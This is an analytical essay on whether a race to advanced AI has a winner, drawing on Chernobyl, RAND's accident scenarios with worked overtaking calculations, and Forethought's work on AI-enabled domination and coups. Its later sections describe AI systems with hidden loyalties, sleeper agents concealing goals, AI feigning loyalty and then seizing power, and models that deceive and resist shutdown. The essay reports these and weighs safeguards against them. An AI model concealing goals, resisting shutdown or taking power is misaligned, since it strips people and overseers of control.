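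Rivals also helped to pay for the clean-up. Soviet workers had enclosed the ruined reactor by November 1986, but haste and strong radiation left the shelter with flaws, and it later began to corrode. A collapse could have released radioactive dust. More than 40 countries, including the United States and most of western Europe, contributed to a new steel arch that cost about €1.5 billion and slid into place over the old shelter in 2016.

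Their motives were partly selfish, since the Soviet Union had other reactors of the same type near Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk and in Lithuania. The CIA judged in 1987 that planned improvements would not bring these reactors up to Western safety standards. A second accident might have sent more of its fallout west. When Lithuania later applied to join the European Union, the EU made closing the Ignalina nuclear plant a condition of membership and helped pay for the closure.

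The fear of a repeat also produced an agreement between the two Cold War blocs. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It came into force a month later. A state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, into another country in amounts that could matter for safety there. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and other data its neighbours need to judge the danger. It can tell them directly or through the IAEA, which must also receive a report.

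The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent for AI incident channels between governments, but its scope is narrow. A state need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, and the convention does not require it to compensate its neighbours. Two more days' notice of Chernobyl could have let governments tell farmers sooner to keep cows indoors, but it would not have prevented the explosion or reduced the fallout. The speed of the negotiations suggests that the Soviet Union's rivals cared more about receiving a warning next time than about keeping the chance to embarrass Moscow again.

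### Relative gains, and who received them

In absolute terms, most of Europe lost something. Britain had to pay to monitor its sheep and gained nothing from the reactor itself. The Soviet Union lost much more, so in relative terms Britain and the United States moved slightly ahead within weeks of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Enormous Soviet Economic Toll Likely* reported that some American officials were already predicting an enormous bill. But this immediate gain mattered little, because the Soviet Union still had its army and its nuclear weapons, and a yearly expense of around 1 percent of the budget did not change the military balance.

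Gorbachev rejected the view that the cost of the accident had forced him to stop the arms race. He pointed out that in January 1986, three months before the accident, he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. But he did say that Chernobyl had shown him more clearly what a nuclear war would be like. If so, it helped bring about arms control, which benefited both sides.

The rivals' only relative gain large enough to matter was the Soviet collapse. Historians disagree about how much Chernobyl contributed to it. Even if it contributed a lot, the accident would not have been useful to a strategist, because the collapse came more than five years later and depended on decisions by Soviet leaders and citizens that no foreign government controlled.

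A state can also gain while its industry loses. NotPetya's victims lost customers to their competitors, but after Chernobyl many voters turned against nuclear power as a whole. Western reactors differed from the Soviet type, but this did not save the industry in Italy. A ban after one firm's accident, a possibility that Bova and colleagues raised, would likewise hurt every AI company. An AI company may therefore have less reason than its government to expect to gain from a foreign competitor's disaster.

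Other industries did well. Two French construction companies, Vinci and Bouygues, led the building of the new arch, so French firms earned money from a clean-up that France helped to pay for.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Radioactive fallout becomes less dangerous on its own. Iodine-131, which caused the thyroid cancers, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and caesium-137 every 30 years. By 2005, decay and clean-up had reduced radiation levels in the affected areas several hundredfold. Fallout also thins with distance, and the heaviest particles from Chernobyl fell within a few tens of kilometres of the plant. An AI system that copied itself to a computer abroad would lose nothing in transit, and it might become more dangerous if it acquired money or more computers. The low spillover share at Chernobyl therefore gives a rival state little reason to expect that time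 and distance would protect it from a runaway AI.

The damage also had an obvious source. Once workers had sealed the reactor, they knew the main release was over, though the land around it would remain contaminated for generations. After an AI failure, the owner might not know whether it had found every copy of the system.

Chernobyl is also a misleading comparison because other countries had little to fear from a working Soviet reactor. The electricity it supplied could not have given Moscow a decisive advantage. American leaders lost nothing when Soviet reactors succeeded, so under the two-state model they had little reason to hope for an accident. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to subordinate it would have a much stronger reason to hope that the system failed, even if the failure would probably harm it more than Chernobyl harmed the United States.

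An AI disaster could also affect the balance of power more directly than Chernobyl. The explosion there destroyed one of the power station's four reactors and left nearly all of the Soviet state's capabilities in place. If a government relied on the same AI systems for its weapons research, intelligence and economy, it could lose all three at once by switching those systems off after an accident. Its rivals could then take advantage without waiting years for a political crisis.

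## RAND's accident scenarios: when the runner-up overtakes the winner

Chernobyl was a single disaster, and its direct costs were small next to the Soviet budget. A country that relies on AI might have accidents every year that together use up much of its gains from the technology. A rival could then overtake it even if no single accident did lasting damage. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) describes how this might happen and writes that "the winner's disaster could quickly become the runner(s)-up's advantage".

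If he is right, a race to advanced AI can have a winner, though perhaps not the state that finishes first. But his conclusion depends on several conditions, and the most important one does not hold in the worst of his scenarios.

### Why accidents might be normal

Jackson starts from *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two features make accidents unavoidable in some systems. One is interactive complexity, where failures in different parts can combine in ways the designers never imagined. For example, two faults might together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. The other is tight coupling, where processes run fast and operators can neither isolate the failed part nor keep things going some other way. A university is complex but has time to spare, so a surprise there does little harm. In a tightly coupled plant, trouble spreads before anyone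 understands it, and an extra safety device may only add another part that can fail.

Companies are now putting AI agents into systems of this kind. Jackson expects accidents because agents act quickly and unpredictably, and these systems are more interconnected than when Perrow wrote. He adapts Perrow's theory slightly, suggesting that the trouble may begin when an AI agent follows apparently clear instructions in an unexpected way, which causes failures elsewhere. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies safety engineering to AI, likewise stresses that accidents can happen even when no component has failed.

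Perrow's theory supports only part of Jackson's argument. Perrow called accidents "normal" because they are inherent in a system, not because they are frequent. His description also doesn't fit every use of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone applying the theory to a particular deployment has to explain which interactions would cause an accident. People have plenty of time to correct an assistant that drafts letters, but they may not have time to correct an agent that balances a power grid.

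Jackson's more direct evidence is a list of recent incidents, including deleted company code and disrupted online services. He also cites a Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, in which only one in five said they had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. This is good evidence that small accidents will continue, but weak evidence that large ones will become common.

### Four scenarios and two races

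Jackson describes four scenarios between radical abundance and human extinction. In all four, advanced AI brings large benefits, but the amount of damage that comes with them varies.

| Scenario | Worldwide result | Accidents | How far the damage spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large net benefit | Mostly small and cheap | Hardly at all between firms or countries |
| 2 | Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent, with sustained disruption | Possibly beyond the firms and countries that adopted AI first |
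| 3 | Small net cost | Frequent, with major disruption and destruction | Across whole industries and countries |
| 4 | Large net cost | Close to catastrophic, but short of extinction | To everyone, again and again |

The harms include crimes committed with AI and unrest over lost jobs, as well as accidents. The no-winner argument concerns alignment failures, which would cause only part of the harm.

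Jackson gives no probabilities, but thinks Scenario 1 is likely the best case. He observes that the harm so far has been modest and has fallen largely on whoever caused it. But his paper appeared on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Most of the known incidents that year put outsiders at risk.

Jackson then divides the race into a sprint and a marathon, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The sprint ends when somebody builds sufficiently advanced AI. In the marathon that follows, countries use the technology and collect its benefits over many years. Jackson adds that each country also bears the harm from its accidents, so the country with the largest accumulated net benefit wins.

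The first developer of AGI could still lose the long-term competition in two ways. Its accidents might do so much damage that it never recovers what it spent on development. Or a runner-up might obtain similar benefits with less damage, because it prepared better or learned from the first developer's mistakes.

### The overtaking example

A small calculation illustrates how a better-prepared runner-up could catch up. The numbers are invented, except for a 5 percent cost advantage that Jackson uses in a sketch of the same idea. Suppose that AI is worth 100 a year to each country, and that accidents cost the winner 95 a year. The winner keeps 5. The runner-up starts three years later, but its accidents cost 5 percent less, or 90.25, so it keeps 9.75. Their accumulated totals are equal after *t* years, when:

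5*t* = 9.75(*t* − 3)

This gives about 6.2 years. A 5 percent difference in costs has such a large effect because it nearly doubles the small amount left over.

If accidents cost the winner 102 a year, it loses a net 2 a year. The runner-up's costs are then 96.9 a year, so it gains a net 3.1. The runner-up is ahead even before it starts, because it has lost nothing while the winner has been losing money.

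The result depends heavily on how costly the accidents are:

| Winner's yearly accident costs | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 18 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After 6.2 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the beginning |

A slight advantage in safety matters within a decade only if accidents wipe out nearly all the benefits of AI. When accidents cause losses of 20 a year, even a runner-up that has none needs 15 years to catch up. The published costs of the 2026 incidents are far below the level at which a 5 percent advantage in safety would make a strategic difference.

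Like Jackson's sketch, the example assumes that costs never change. But the winner has accidents first and can learn from them. If it matched the runner-up's costs after five years, it would still be 5.5 ahead and stay ahead.

The runner-up could benefit from lower development costs. If the winner had spent 15 more on the sprint, its first three years of net benefits would only repay the difference, and the runner-up would take the lead as soon as it began. Jackson notes that American investment already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. However, a country that came second in the sprint may have spent nearly as much. Countries that never joined the sprint would more clearly save money, because they could adopt the technology after others had paid to develop it and discover its faults.

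### When the damage spreads

Jackson says his remark about the winner's disaster applies only if the other competitors suffer less than the winner, either because the damage stays with the winner or because their own preparations protect them. But he generally assumes that the benefits of AI stay with whoever adopts it while the costs spread more widely. His remark also refers particularly to Scenarios 3 and 4, in which damage spreads furthest.

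A country still waiting for advanced AI can suffer from the winner's accidents without receiving any of the benefits. Suppose a tenth of the winner's annual damage of 95 reaches the runner-up, less the 5 percent that the runner-up's better defences prevent. Once the runner-up adopts AI, its total damage is still 90.25 a year. But it has already lost 27 by then, so it needs almost 12 years to overtake the winner instead of 6.2. If half the damage reaches it, it needs almost 35 years, and if all of it does, 63.

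Jackson acknowledges this problem in a note, writing that the runner-up in Scenario 3 might take a very long time to recover from such losses but would still do better than the winner. With costs of 102 and all the damage crossing the border, the runner-up would do better only after 59 years.

Overtaking means little in Scenario 4, because both sides lose every year. If accidents do the winner 200 a year in damage, twice its benefits, and strike everybody else too, the winner loses 100 a year. The runner-up has slightly better defences, but it loses 190 a year until it adopts AI because it has no benefits to offset the damage. When it adopts AI after three years, it has lost 570 and the winner 300. It then loses 90 a year, so it catches up by only 10 a year. The two draw level 30 years from the start, when each has lost 3,000.

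Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents, would still be valuable in such a world, and Jackson thinks it might decide which countries survive. But everyone would be worse off than if nobody had built the technology, even though no AI had taken over and people might have contained each accident. The conclusion of the no-winner argument can therefore be true when every failure is partial, if failures are frequent and widespread enough.

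Each country might also keep using AI in these conditions. In the example, adopting it reduces the runner-up's yearly loss from 190 to 90. Adoption makes sense for a country as long as it adds little to the damage that country suffers, even though all of them would prefer a world without AI.

Jackson could not easily avoid this result by confining the damage to the winner. A winner that suffered only from its own systems could switch them off once they did more harm than good. A lasting net loss is more plausible if the winner cannot stop the damage alone, perhaps because criminals and other countries also use the technology. In that case, its rivals would have trouble escaping the damage too.

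Real accidents could spread through shared technology. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that when many organisations build on the same underlying model, one weakness can appear in all of their systems. A rough comparison is an ordinary software failure in 2024, when a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in many countries. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide, so over half of the damage may have fallen outside the country where the error began. The figures don't measure how much of it reached a rival such as China.

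### When the winner keeps its lead

The runner-up also has to obtain the technology. In the example with costs of 95, it overtakes after about twice its initial delay, so with a ten-year delay it would wait more than 20 years. If the winner kept advanced AI to itself and continued to earn even a small net benefit, the runner-up would never catch up.

Jackson expects any monopoly to be temporary, and the present gap between the United States and China supports his view. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. With that delay, the runner-up in the example would overtake the winner after about one year. But Lohn was comparing models, and an economy may take much longer to put a new model to use than a rival takes to copy it.

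A country that always stayed six months behind might also earn less from its AI, and a 5 percent lead in benefits would be enough to cancel the runner-up's 5 percent advantage in accident costs. If the winner's better models were worth 105 a year instead of 100, the winner would keep 10 after accidents, slightly more than the runner-up's 9.75.

A decisive lead would make the totals irrelevant, because the runner-up would have no time to catch up. Jackson sets aside this possibility and the possibility that rivals might sabotage the winner. In a companion RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) identify the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage as a reason for an all-out race. A government that expects such an advantage has little reason to find a years-long contest reassuring.

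### The price of resilience

Jackson finds that neither the United States nor China treats resilience as a source of national advantage in its AI strategy. The US AI Action Plan emphasises speed, while China's plans include risk monitoring and emergency response mainly as safety measures. The European Union emphasises safety more but does not present it as a way to get ahead of rivals.

Jackson proposes measures that he compares to firebreaks in a forest. Companies could limit how quickly agents act and what they can access. Power and water companies could keep ways of operating without AI, and data centre operators could learn to shut down one customer's system without cutting off the others. Clear rules on liability and insurance would give firms a reason to prepare. Jackson argues that these measures need not slow AI development because they mostly concern how people use AI.

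Precautions may still reduce what a country gains from AI. Precautions based on Perrow's theory would loosen the connections between systems and leave more time to notice errors, but Jackson concedes that some of the most valuable uses of AI depend on tight connections and fast responses. In the example, if precautions reduced the runner-up's benefits by 5 percent, it would gain 4.75 a year, less than the winner's 5, so it would never overtake the winner.

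An accident can also reach a careful company through a careless supplier. This reduces what each company gains from protecting itself, so each may spend too little on protection. Governments can require better protection from domestic companies, but they cannot easily require it of foreign companies whose AI their citizens use.

Organisations may be able to do better than Perrow feared, since air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews run complex, dangerous operations with very few disasters. Jackson draws on similar research about how infrastructure managers cope with errors. It is much less clear that a whole country could maintain such discipline across thousands of companies, or that a rival would not copy its methods.

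The American security think tank CNAS (2025) makes a more modest case for managing AI risks. It argues that a disaster could derail technological progress, so good risk management supports innovation. This would give a leading country a reason to invest in resilience even if no rival stood to overtake it.

### American and Chinese exposure

Lohn, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the United States and China are running different races. American companies are trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, in the hope of reaching AGI that can improve itself. Chinese companies want to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes. Lohn was discussing theft and hacking, but his distinction suggests that the two countries would also have different kinds of accident.

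The United States would probably be first to discover how the most capable systems fail. A setback might also hurt its economy badly, because so much investment depends on the expected returns from AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that American economic growth in the first half of 2025 was only 0.1 percent excluding spending on information-processing equipment and software. An accident that made investors doubt those returns could therefore cost far more than the physical damage.

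China may have more accidents involving machines and everyday services than the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes China's rapid introduction of robotaxis, delivery drones and phones with agents that operate apps for their users. CSIS counts more than two million factory robots in China in 2024, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the United States. Not all of these robots run on advanced AI, but they give AI systems more opportunities to cause physical harm.

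The spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent developed in Austria, shows how quickly such exposure can grow. In March 2026 several Chinese local governments offered money to support projects like it, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). The national cybersecurity response team then warned that attackers could take complete control of the agent. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the central government told state enterprises and agencies not to install it on office computers. The warnings came fairly early, but local officials had already encouraged adoption.

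Surveys disagree about which country uses more AI. CSIS compares three:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

None of them measures how much damage a failure would do. A bank that lets an agent move money is far more exposed than one whose employees use a chatbot to write emails, though both might count as users.

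Damage from AI failures might also spread more easily from China to the United States than the other way. Lohn notes that American companies do not offer their leading AI services in China and that the Chinese government also blocks them. This should protect Chinese users from some American failures. But American companies are adopting Chinese models, which anyone can download. CSIS gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A flaw in such a model could cause trouble in the United States, and its Chinese developer could not remotely fix every downloaded copy.

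The separation is incomplete, however. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, so a financial crisis in the United States could hurt them even if no AI system crossed the border. American developers also accuse Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones. If that practice passes on hidden weaknesses as well as abilities, similar accidents could occur in both countries.

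China appears better prepared on paper. According to The Strategist, it became the first country to plan explicitly for AI incidents at the national level when it listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its February 2025 emergency plan. Caixin's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) contrasts China's compulsory filing and approval before release with the US federal government's voluntary approach, though California and New York have passed binding safety laws. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) was still arguing for comprehensive emergency procedures.

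But the newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the Chinese guidelines for AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced systems only briefly. A compulsory approval process may also miss dangers that appear only after millions of people use a system. Jackson's overtaking result can depend on a cost difference of 5 percent, and neither emergency plans nor adoption surveys measure resilience anywhere near that precisely. They cannot show whether China or the United States would suffer less from the same accident, let alone which would be ahead several years later.

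## AI that obeys its owner and lets it dominate

The accidents in Jackson's scenarios happen because AI systems do things nobody wanted, but an AI system can also do great harm by following orders. A government or company that kept control of a superintelligence might use it to subordinate other countries or to take power from its own country's citizens. Somebody may well win the race in that case, though the winner could be a much smaller group than the country that paid for the technology.

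### Whose orders the AI follows

An AI system that helps a dictator find dissidents is "aligned" if that is what he intends. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks from AGI. Solving alignment would remove only one of them, a takeover by AGI with goals of its own. People could still misuse obedient AGI or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. A series of smaller disruptions could also end in collapse, and people could gradually hand over power to systems that each do what their users ask. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that misuse might become more likely if a takeover by misaligned AI turned out to be unrealistic. Progress in alignment would then weaken the no-winner argument while making domination easier.

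Developers could try to build AI that serves everyone it affects, or at least refuses illegal orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, predicts that they will instead build AI that takes orders, because such systems are probably easier to make and people who run AGI projects like power. This is a guess about motives, and its author hopes to be wrong. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect strong pressure to build AI that obeys the law, particularly for military and government use, where many people will want to check that it does. They worry that a determined leader could overcome that pressure.

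### From automated research to domination abroad

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a lead in AI might grow into a decisive advantage. This would begin when AI can do the work of researchers. Forethought estimates in its coup report that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one leading project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a person. Because the copies never sleep, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Some could design better AI, which would speed up everything else.

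Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that its author calls speculative, describes the economic stage. Economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. When two of them grow at the same rate, a country with eight times the output of another keeps eight times the output. But AGI and capable robots would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then accelerate, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. The essay models this with the equation:

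*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Rearranging the equation gives 1/*Y*(*t*) = 1/*Y*₀ − *kt*. The reciprocals of two countries' outputs therefore fall at the same speed, and the difference between them stays constant. If a leader starts with 60 percent of world output and does not trade with the rest, the two develop as follows:

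| Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

In this example, the rest of the world triples its output but still becomes irrelevant. Actual growth could not follow the equation forever, because technology would eventually reach its limits and the laggards would catch up. The essay suggests that the leader could make its position permanent if, while ahead, it claimed resources in space, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

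The leader needs more than half of world output to start with, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent, apparently by multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output, now about one to three, by eight. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

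No country makes everything it needs, so the leader would badly hurt its own economy by cutting off trade. In the essay's example, cutting off trade reduces everyone's output by two-thirds. If the leader's economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. A government might accept such a loss for lasting dominance, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms.

Forethought treats the spread of technology as a more serious obstacle. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover. Companies in the leading country will also want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, an American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to stop American companies from making such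 deals.

Declared US policy is almost the opposite of the strategy of outgrowing rivals. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which separated the industrialising countries from the rest, and announces a plan for "global dominance through technology exports". Exports may bring influence and revenue, but on Forethought's account they would also help other countries keep up. Export controls on chips fit the strategy better.

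Copying helps a follower less when the leader is growing faster. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to a bicycle race in which two riders reach a downhill stretch, where the time between them stays the same but the distance increases. Suppose China's whole economy followed the same path as America's, with the six-month delay that Lohn estimated for its AI models. If output doubled every 30 years, China's economy would be about 1 percent smaller than America's. If it doubled every year, China's would be 29 percent smaller, and if it doubled every month, America's would be 64 times as large.

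Domination through growth alone would therefore require faster growth than any economy has approached. Forethought estimates that machines and factories would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, a rival six months behind would be weaker but far from helpless. The essay later adds that growth could be faster if AI first improved itself well beyond AGI. An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the related point that spying and leaking happen at human speed and might fall behind research done by machines.

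The last stage is military. A country with a larger economy can buy more weapons, but that alone does not protect it from nuclear missiles, so poor states with nuclear weapons can deter rich ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one way to prevent retaliation. AI could analyse intelligence well enough to locate an enemy's warheads and submarines, and a first strike could then destroy them. Forethought's essay excludes military action, so it does not explain how an economically dominant country would overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

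### From control to domination at home

Dictators need soldiers who are willing to shoot, officials who carry out decrees, and workers who keep the economy going. Each of these groups can refuse, and Forethought's coup report argues that AI could remove this check by replacing them. It describes three ways a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might exploit this change, even in an established democracy.

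One way is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. In the report's military example, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the designers train them to follow both the law and his orders without deciding which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the government buys the robots, so the people who approve the purchase may see no reason to object.

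An AI's loyalty can also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AI could tell it to give the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on, and eventually an army might buy robots that passed every security test and later turned on the government. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. These experiments show that a model can conceal a purpose, but not that the purpose would survive several generations of development and an army's tests.

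The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials might use them to design weapons without human engineers who could alert the public, or to hack the army's existing robots. The same systems could find weaknesses in the constitution and write propaganda. The plotters might not need to defeat the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units did not intervene.

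Once in power, the AI's owner would have less to fear than earlier usurpers did. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, and the owner could replace even its allies.

Seizing power at home could also make it easier to dominate other countries. According to Forethought's growth essay, the United States probably wouldn't make a coordinated effort to outgrow the world, because American companies compete with each other and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group that had seized power with obedient AI could overrule both the companies and the objectors. *AI-enabled coups*, the AI Alignment Forum post presenting the coup report, says that similar dynamics could let somebody take over the world.

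The proposed safeguards divide power in advance. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Companies would have outsiders search their models for secret loyalties, and would share their most capable systems with several independent groups. According to the report, such measures could reduce the danger to a very low level if work on them begins early. But a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would centralise AI development, which the report advises governments not to do unless they must.

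### Who wins

The usual argument for an American race is that it would protect liberal democracy from Chinese authoritarianism. Katzke and Futerman reply that a successful project would probably destroy American democracy. A superintelligence able to defeat any foreign army would also give whoever commanded it, perhaps one company or part of the security establishment, a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee such a group or how courts could enforce rulings against it.

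Katzke and Futerman's argument moves from foreign to domestic power, a step that needs some defence, and Forethought's analysis supplies much of it. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would be useful for the tasks a coup requires. Nuclear weapons are different, because nobody can police a city with them and thousands of people have to help operate them. American presidents have controlled enough of them to destroy any country since the Cold War, and none has used them to close Congress.

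Katzke and Futerman disagree with Forethought about whether a democracy could protect itself. They compare a safe system to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. It would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and somebody would have to work out which principles and how to make the system follow them. They think a race would leave too little time for this and keep the public out of it. They also doubt that any institution could effectively limit power on such a scale. If none could, the best Americans could hope for would be "enlightened despotism". Forethought is more optimistic, partly because it imagines several AI projects and suppliers that could check one another. A race for a decisive advantage makes that less likely, because its purpose is to put one project far ahead.

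Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example in which the United States weighs a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence against a 20 percent risk that China builds one. Including the risk of a coup changes the comparison. Let *q* be the probability that the people in charge of the system seize power at home, given that it stays under control. For a citizen who thinks a coup is as bad as Chinese domination, the total risk of building is 10 percent plus 90 percent of *q*, which exceeds 20 percent once *q* is greater than one in nine. For a citizen who thinks a domestic dictator is only half as bad as a foreign one, *q* has to exceed two in nine.

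If the leaders who make the decision expect to command the system themselves, they may ignore *q* and compare 10 percent with 20, or count a seizure of power as a benefit. A government that says it is racing for national survival may therefore be taking a risk that its citizens would refuse.

| Outcome | People who command the AI | Other citizens of their country | Rival governments |
|---|---|---|---|
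| Domination abroad while democracy survives at home | Gain | Probably gain | Lose their independence |
| Domination abroad and a coup at home | Gain most | Lose political power, perhaps for good | Lose their independence |
| A coup at home without domination abroad | Gain | Lose political power | Face a neighbour with fewer limits on its leaders |
| AI escapes control after the victory | Gain briefly, if at all | Lose | Lose |

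The table leaves out some people whose interests are harder to judge. Citizens of a rival dictatorship might lose less than their rulers, or even gain, if a democratic winner spread its own form of government. The winner's allies might share its prosperity but would have to trust it not to leave them behind next. Forethought's growth essay gives the example of 100 people with equal wealth, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or binding commitment might hold a bloc of democracies together, but an ally has reason to ask for the commitment before the race ends.

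### Doubts about a decisive advantage

Every outcome that involves domination abroad depends on a decisive advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers overestimate their chance of getting one. Racers seem to assume that AI at some level would defeat anyone whose AI is even one level lower. The two philosophers find it more plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the lead. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build however clever the designer is.

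A long lead may be hard to get, because catching up is easier than discovering something new. Competitors can train models on the leader's outputs, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand attacks by the most capable states. States that expect to fall behind could also sabotage the leader's project.

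China seems unlikely to fall far behind for lack of expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. China also receives nearly 70 percent of AI patents, though the number of patents does not measure their importance. The United States has an advantage in capital, which matters a great deal for training the largest models.

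The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 lends a little support to these doubts. It gave the United States enormous influence but not control over the Soviet Union, which had obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. The comparison is imperfect because AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, might be able to design better versions of itself and find foreign spies.

The strongest objection to the philosophers is that AI capability could leap so rapidly that a six-month lead would be huge. They answer, as Katzke and Futerman do, that such a leap would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. This makes a clean victory less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows how much harder control becomes as progress speeds up.

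### Whether the winner would stay in charge

The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute challenges the idea of a winner more strongly. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, and that the first state to build it "would not control or possess it for long if at all".

By Aguirre's standard, people control an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people would fail to control a superintelligence in this sense. A superintelligence that resisted control would be a faster and better strategist than its controllers. Competition and the desire to save labour would lead people to hand over decisions to it. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly, and in too much depth,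 for people to have meaningful control over it.

The argument about perfect alignment matters most here, because it applies even if the AI wants to obey. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning employees would find ways round an executive who was so rarely available, until the company ran itself. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and thinks such arguments are becoming harder to rebut.

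The executive has certainly lost control of daily decisions, but it is less clear that he has lost what he cares about. For Chin and colleagues, control depends on achieving one's goals, so an owner whose company still pursued his goals would have a good deal of it. A ruler who told an aligned superintelligence to disarm a rival might understand almost nothing about how it did so and still get what he asked for. He would run into trouble if he had not thought through what he wanted, or if the system had to interpret his wishes in situations he could not follow. Aguirre's analogy therefore depends heavily on "goal divergence", which perfect alignment is supposed to exclude.

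Aguirre's evidence from present systems has a similar weakness. He cites models that deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down. This supports his argument about resistance to control, but it is weak evidence about fully aligned systems. He also concedes that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers proceeded with extreme care and mathematically verified each system before making it more capable. He thinks they would have to reverse almost all of their current priorities to do this.

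Even if Aguirre is right that control eventually becomes impossible, an owner might keep it long enough to do lasting harm. AI does not have to be superintelligent to help stage a coup, so a ruler might use it before then. Aguirre would answer that the interval is short, because he expects AGI to improve itself into superintelligence faster than most people assume. The rival's government would have lost its independence in either case, and it would matter little to that government whether it was ruled by a foreign president or by the AI that had replaced him.

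A coup could also bring about the loss of control that Aguirre predicts. Forethought notes that plotters might rely on AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and that the AI could seize power for itself after their coup succeeded. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* explains that plotters would be especially vulnerable because they have to trust the AI to take power and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. A usurper would also remove ordinary institutions that might have contained a misaligned system.

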